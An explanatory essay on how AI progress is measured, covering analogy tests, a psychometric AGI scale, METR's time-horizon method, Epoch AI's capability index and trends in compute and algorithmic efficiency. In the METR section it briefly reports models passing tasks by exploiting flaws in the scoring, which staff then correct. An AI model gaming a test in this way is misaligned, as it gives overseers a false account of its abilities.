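At the pace Mitchell reported, analogical reasoning would have advanced only another 3.5 percentage points between 2012 and 2026. A classic test in her field uses letter strings: if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become? In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on such problems, according to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026).

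Mitchell doubted that this was general ability. She and Martha Lewis rearranged the alphabet, so that models could no longer rely on a familiar sequence, and gave the problems to 136 people and three GPT models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that the people did significantly better than any of the models, and that even small changes to the alphabet hurt the models' results. A 2025 follow-up found that newer models did better on rearranged alphabets when they could write and run code, though a sceptic might say that the code was doing part of the reasoning.

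Scores on other abstract puzzles have since risen very quickly. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* cites scores of roughly 10–18% for versions of GPT-5 in 2025, and The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 85% in April 2026. On the interactive ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% later that year. Nobody has shown that these puzzles cover all of analogical reasoning, but 3.5% is still very hard to defend as the share of the distance covered since 2012.

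Progress in language has also been much faster than the veterans' rates implied. At Cardie's rate of 20% in twenty years, the field would have gained another 13 points by 2026 and be about a third of the way along, yet models now write fluently and answer difficult questions about long documents. Progress in robotic grasping is harder to judge because no agreed scale shows whether robots have covered 1% or 30% of the distance, but they remain well short of people at household work, as Dollar's answer would suggest.

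The lack of a scale affects every field on Hanson's list. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that solving a problem such as image recognition or essay writing reveals more of what human-level ability involves, so the estimated total distance grows as the field progresses. A researcher could therefore honestly answer 10% in both 2012 and 2022, despite a decade of rapid improvement. Hanson asked respondents to keep to the old definition of the field, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because they still judge "human level" with today's knowledge.

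### Measuring the fraction with psychological tests

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to set the scale in advance. It uses ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The paper divides each ability into narrower skills, with example tasks that anyone can use to grade a model by hand. A full score requires mastery of everything tested, which is a higher bar than having a university degree.

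| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

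Hanson's formula gives a very different answer for these scores. The total rose by 30 points in the 2.4 years between the two models' releases, and at that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But 23 of the 43 missing points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4. Adding vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero, accounted for a third of the gain and can happen only once.

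Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined each gap separately in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of them, including the tendency to invent facts, which lowered GPT-5's memory retrieval score by four points. They think lasting memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

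No 2026 model has an official score. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores in November. The most striking advances of 2026 would barely change the total anyway. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing, and perfect reasoning would add only three points. That is reasonable for a scale whose maximum is the level of a well-educated adult, but a new score would therefore depend mostly on memory, perception and speed. The scale also leaves out six physical and sensory abilities from the psychologists' list, such as touch and movement, so it does not measure robotic grasping, where Dollar saw slow progress.

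Equal weighting has also drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that memory matters more than speed, because a mind can learn and reason slowly but cannot build on experience if it retains nothing. He proposes weights based partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. His full set of example weights raises GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%. The increase is surprising given his emphasis on memory, and it happens because his weights reduce memory storage from 10% to 7%.

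The way the scores are combined matters more than the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* averages over a range of formulas, from a plain mean to formulas that fall sharply if any one ability is weak. This lowers GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%. The stricter formulas give a total of zero whenever one ability scores zero, so the paper replaces zeros with a very small number, and the exact figures depend on that choice. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the paper's underlying point and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

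Reynolds also objects to testing a model only once. A model might solve 70% of a set of reasoning problems today but 30% of similar ones tomorrow, in a new session without its earlier notes. Many systems make up for poor memory by rereading long records of past work, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a workaround that becomes costly and unreliable over weeks.

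## Measuring models across many tasks: time horizons and capability indices

Most benchmarks eventually saturate, becoming too easy to measure further progress, as the mathematics part of Hendrycks and colleagues' scale already has. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and small differences near that limit may be chance.

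On a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored 13.4% in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. But the percentages alone don't show how much better a model with 44.7% on the new test is than one with 86.4% on the old one. A measure that spans many years has to put easy and hard tasks on one scale. The research group METR does this by timing how long people need for each task, while Epoch AI calculates each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it.

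### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the time horizon is not how long a model can work alone, though people often read it that way.

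The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. In one eight-hour task, a programmer speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips. Each task has to be a connected piece of work, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task.

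METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When nobody has successfully completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

The AI model then gets tools, such as a way to run code, and attempts each task about six to eight times. Staff look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those results.

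Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be rearranged to give the chance of success as

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2. The fitting procedure chooses the *h* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% time horizon:

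*h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and *β* about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the tasks the model can do from about a day and a half of human work to little more than an hour.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model may succeed reliably on some and fail reliably on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

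### The trend since 2019

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
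| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The leading time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold), and every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold).

The choice of tasks affects these rates. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and the new tasks shortened it by a fifth. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the estimated growth between them was faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It also remeasured only 14 models and kept its old estimates for models from before 2023.

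The larger set soon became too easy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated. When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch up near the maximum, but a time horizon becomes very uncertain, because METR can set an upper limit only with tasks that the model fails. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR then found an error in its curve fitting, and correcting it lowered the estimate to just under 12 hours. Although she works at METR, Cotra (2026) declined to take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

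METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The confidence intervals for Mythos and Opus 4.6 overlap almost completely, so these tasks can't establish that Mythos has the longer horizon.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks to do one. Even for the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take.

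METR published results from a harder set of tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one working week and says horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. Both news stories say the doubling time in METR's original chart was four months, but the 2025 figure was about seven.

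Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week on the new scale therefore still refers to work that someone can check fairly easily.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Critics object that METR's tasks mostly involve software, and METR agrees that the results do not transfer directly to other jobs. It has found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands across all economically valuable tasks. If so, the growth rate is more informative about AI in general than any one horizon.

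The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's original paper lists 16 kinds of "messiness" that make work harder for AI. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* highlights several, including irreversible mistakes, limited resources that each attempt uses up, and success that is hard to measure. Models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR also found that models scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. For instance, a program can pass every test and still need hours of cleanup before a team could use it.

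*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies to argue that time horizons estimated from benchmarks are far longer than those in real work. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For September, Naam compares the leading benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes of real work, a 133-fold difference.

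Some of the gap may come from the method. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from Epoch AI's index, not measured directly by METR. An 80% horizon is also sensitive to requests that no model could fulfil. If a fifth of a company's requests are impossible or too vague, even an excellent model can't exceed 80% on the shortest tasks, and its 80% horizon falls to almost nothing. METR's clean tasks exclude most such requests, which are common in real offices.

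Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. This is harder to explain away than shorter horizons in messy work, which METR can accept as long as they grow at a similar pace. If they grow more slowly as well, the trend on clean tasks is a poor guide to when AI could take over ordinary jobs. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle this, but they are evidence against simply extending METR's trend line.

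The human times are another problem. METR times professionals who are new to each task, but someone already working on the project could finish sooner because they know the code. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. However, METR averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that including attempts where people gave up or failed would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

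### How sensitive the horizons are to the statistics

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail easy ones. Fitting the curve to these failures flattens all of it, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this hypothetical model was strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

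Using other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons. A curve with the same steepness for every model did best when METR tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. METR's standard method lets the steepness vary between models, which apparently adds more noise than information.

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on a few tasks whose text is public. Without the public tasks, its horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because it did very well on a small group of machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is good at that type of work in general. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

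Errors in the human times matter too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. With so much noise, the tasks that appear longest probably do so partly because their lengths were overestimated. One correction for this lowers leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. Most of these adjustments lower the estimates, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is more likely too high than too low, at least on tasks like METR's.

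The doubling time is much more stable. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. This is expected of an exponential trend, because an error that doubles every horizon moves the line on the chart up without changing its slope. An error changes the growth rate only if it affects long and short tasks differently. ErnestScribbler could not test one such possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. Their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an average expert, and growth would look slower than it was.

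Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. His reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty barely rises between 2 minutes and 30 minutes, but otherwise rises fairly steadily. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

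Leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so growth measured from 2023 or 2024 probably looks faster than the underlying improvement was. But this can't explain all of the speed-up, because the horizon doubled about every four months above the flat stretch, rising from 40 minutes for o1 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in just under a year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

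Epoch AI's method needs no human times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, few of which any one model has taken in full. It uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners developed for comparing students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

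1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

For a small example, suppose an older model has taken two benchmarks and a newer model only the harder one:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
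|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 12% |
| Newer model | Not tested | 50% |

Let both slopes be 1 and the difficulty of X be 0. The older model scored 50% on X, so its capability is also 0. It scored 12% on Y, which corresponds to odds of 12 to 88. The natural logarithm of those odds is about −2, so Y is 2 units harder than X. The newer model scored 50% on Y, so its capability is 2. The formula then predicts that it would score 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%, on X, which it never took.

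The index links tests through models that have taken more than one of them, so it can continue after one benchmark saturates. For example, MMLU can still help compare GPT-3 with GPT-4, and newer tests compare GPT-4 with its successors.

The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. As with chess ratings, only differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the index combines results into a single score, it also doesn't show gaps in particular abilities.

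If most of the index's benchmarks test programming, mathematics and answering written questions, it will mostly measure those skills. AI companies also know which benchmarks people watch and can train for them, which may raise a model's score by more than its general ability. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one, but it doesn't help if companies concentrate on the kinds of task that are common across the benchmarks.

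### Faster growth since 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The time horizons METR measures have also grown faster in recent years, doubling every 131 days since 2023 compared with every 196 days over the whole period. The two projects use different tasks and units, so their agreement is better evidence of a real acceleration than either result alone.

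The two measures are not fully independent, however, because both rely mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check. These are also the tasks on which AI companies can most easily use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies began using it heavily in reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on checkable tasks could therefore have accelerated much more than AI's overall usefulness.

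In the workers' evaluations that Mertens and colleagues collected, AI's success rate on 90-minute office tasks rose only from about 60% to just over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. METR's horizon is about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released at the start of that period, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released near the end. With a steepness of 0.6 for both models, METR's curve gives success rates of about 16% and 63% on 90-minute software tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the standards of success differ, but AI seems to have started out far better at office work than at software work and to have improved much more slowly at it.

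Another jump seemed to come in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company calculated ECI scores for its own models partly from internal benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public scores. On its graph, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos about 161. The models came out two months apart, but at the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, an 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

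Anthropic's estimate of the new growth rate depends almost entirely on where the faster period begins. The rate is 28.8 points a year if the period begins with Opus 4.5 and 67.4 if it begins with Opus 4.6. The higher estimate is based on little more than two neighbouring models, and a single unusually good model can produce almost any slope over two months. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the earlier trend. Mythos may have been larger than the Opus models, in which case the jump would be a one-off gain from size.

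Anthropic attributed the gain to human research rather than help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

METR's November results fit a steady fast trend better than a lasting surge. If the leading horizon had doubled every month from 16 hours in April, it would have passed 500 hours by September. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, has a reported horizon of about 40 hours. Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, that is a doubling about every four months, much the same as in 2025. The February and September figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison could hide a modest change of pace, but not a shift to monthly doublings.

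### What the two measures have in common

The two methods use almost the same mathematics. METR's curve compares the logarithm of a model's time horizon with the logarithm of a task's length, just as the ECI compares capability with difficulty. METR sets difficulty in advance by how long the task takes humans, whereas Epoch AI estimates it from the models' scores. Because METR uses logarithms, a steady rise in the ECI corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons.

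METR's unit is easier to understand, since most people roughly know what a day's work is. But it depends on human time being a good proxy for difficulty, which Fithian's flat stretch contradicts for tasks of a few minutes. The ECI avoids that assumption, but a reader can't tell from a score of 160 what a model could do in an office. Forecasters who want a date for AGI have to decide for themselves what horizon or score would be enough.

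Both measures leave out much of what people do at work. Each task starts fresh, so a model never has to remember what a colleague told it months earlier or learn a job over six months. Few tasks involve negotiating with other people, deciding which problem is worth solving, or handling physical objects. A model could have a time horizon of a year on METR's scale and still be unable to replace an office manager or an electrician.

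Neither measure can be applied to the 1980s. The ECI needs a chain of shared benchmarks, and nobody can link XCON, Sphinx or Deep Thought to GPT-4 because each of those earlier systems could take only the tests built for its own task. A time horizon needs a system that can at least attempt varied tasks, so METR's record begins with GPT-2. Extending its 196-day doubling time backwards from 2 seconds in 2019 would give an absurd horizon of less than a billionth of a billionth of a second in 1985, when XCON was doing configuration work that took human specialists far longer.

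## Computing power and better algorithms as sources of progress

Benchmarks measure the results of AI development. The inputs have a longer record, because researchers can often work out from an old paper how much arithmetic its system needed. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with fewer operations. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

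effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain.

For example, if a company performs five times as many operations as last year, and its new methods need half as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown tenfold.

### Training compute from the 1980s to 2026

Hand-written expert systems such as XCON needed no training compute. For systems that did learn, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 notable examples from 1952 to 2022. They found three trends:

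| Period | Systems | Operations, start to end of trend | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | All (19) | 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 | 21 months |
| 2010–2022 | Ordinary (77) | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^22 | 6 months |
| Late 2015–2022 | Unusually large (16) | 4 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^23 | 10 months |

The first trend line passes through about 2 × 10^10 operations in 1986, the year of the famous backpropagation paper. A modern phone could perform that many in a fraction of a second. Growth sped up around 2010 with deep neural networks. In late 2015, large companies began to train systems such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo with far more compute than anyone else was using.

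The early trend is based on only 19 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the unusually large systems form a separate group. Estimates from short periods can also be misleading. An OpenAI analysis of 2012–2018 found a doubling time of 3.4 months, while another researcher found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018–2020.

Since 2020 the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year, or doubled about every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is roughly 3 × 10^16 times the 1986 figure, or one doubling every eight and a half months for 39 years. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so there may have been larger runs.

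### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Until 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Researchers therefore hardly needed larger budgets to sustain that growth.

Training compute has since grown much too fast for hardware alone to explain. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. Because the factors multiply, we compare their shares using logarithms, and log 1.49 / log 5.2 is about 0.24. Cheaper chips therefore account for about a quarter of the growth and larger budgets for three quarters.

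### Estimating the gain from algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a fixed score and comparing how much compute methods from different years need to reach it. If an older method needs 10^20 operations and a newer one 10^18, the gain is 100-fold. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

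In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this for language by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published systems. The model estimates how much of the improvement came from scale and attributes the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. The drawback is that anything else the statistical model misses also counts as algorithmic progress.

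Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, with a doubling time of eight months. The two figures do not quite agree, since doubling every eight months is 2.83-fold growth a year, while 22,000-fold over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the total could be about ten times too high, because better methods and larger budgets arrived together and their effects are hard to separate.

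In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the total gain from better algorithms by measuring individual improvements. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for what they had not tested, the total stayed under 100-fold.

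Gundlach and colleagues attribute the missing gain to improvements that matter much more at large scale. Before 2017 the standard design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Its successor, the Transformer, compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. The researchers trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was on trend for a notable model in 2023 but well below the largest budgets, gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

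The other improvement that depends on scale is a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers published a rule for this in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold gain by 2023 to the correction and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they included. Their estimate of the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

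### How many ideas were behind it

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, most of the gain in efficiency came from two ideas, and a steady average rate does not show the long periods between them when little improved.

But the estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train Transformers well, and similar effort on LSTMs might have narrowed their disadvantage. Ho and colleagues looked for scale-dependent gains in their data and found them negligible. Gundlach's controlled experiments are better evidence that such gains exist, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

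Neither study directly tested the effect of better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published model designs with each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Their oldest design, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to Transformers, the largest gain in Gundlach's list. They also warn that small models benefit most from carefully filtered text.

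Patel and Han argue that much model research is useful because it keeps training stable across hundreds of thousands of chips. Such an improvement may save no operations in a small test, but a huge run would fail without it. Two ideas may therefore explain most of the measured efficiency gains, while many smaller ones made it possible to use so much compute.

If gains depend on scale, there is also no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models that use more compute but no new ideas. The series improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM and by 0% when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the choice of baseline hardly distorts AI companies' own estimates, because they probably compare new methods with those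 of a few months earlier, at similar scale. The companies have not published the data that would confirm this.

### Five years at these rates

Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year until the end of 2031, and algorithms improve at either Gundlach's rate or Ho's. Both algorithmic rates cover the years up to 2023, so applying them now assumes that they still hold.

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
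|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 | 3,125 |
| Algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 41 |
| Algorithms, Ho and colleagues | 2.83 | 182 |
| Effective compute, slower algorithms | 10.5 | about 128,000 |
| Effective compute, faster algorithms | 14.2 | about 567,000 |

A modest disagreement about the yearly rate compounds to a more than fourfold difference after five years. Training compute alone rose more than a thousandfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, so this projection includes another increase at least that large. In both versions, larger budgets account for about half of the growth in effective compute, again measured in logarithms.

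### The falling price of a given score

The price of using a finished model has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

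The price of a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Part of the fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins, or from companies selling below cost. Cheaper chips can explain only about a sixth of the fall, since their performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year.

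Other estimates vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that is expensive when it first appears can be almost free two years later. The paper also found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models cost more to run because they do far more work on each problem.

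### How well inputs predict capability

More compute has reliably produced better models when the methods stayed the same, but much less reliably when the methods changed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, the more capable model, needed less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training.

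OpenAI has since published data that show the same problem in more detail. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this loss as a common measure of progress and released the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out.

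By contrast, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), but the ECI shows no matching jump. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI also measured the loss on a small dataset, so some of the change could be an artefact.

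The faster rise in ECI scores from 2024 also could not have been predicted from training compute, which had been growing at much the same rate since 2020. Epoch AI found that the change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the use of more computing power for each answer. Compute trends therefore indicate the general direction of progress over five or ten years reasonably well, but they are a poor way to predict what the next model will be able to do.

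### Whether the growth can continue

Money is the most obvious limit. If the largest training run cost $1 billion today, growth of 3.5-fold a year would bring it to about $525 billion in five years. That is five times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts at $65 billion and $40 billion respectively. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so it cannot multiply many more times without taking up a large part of the world economy.

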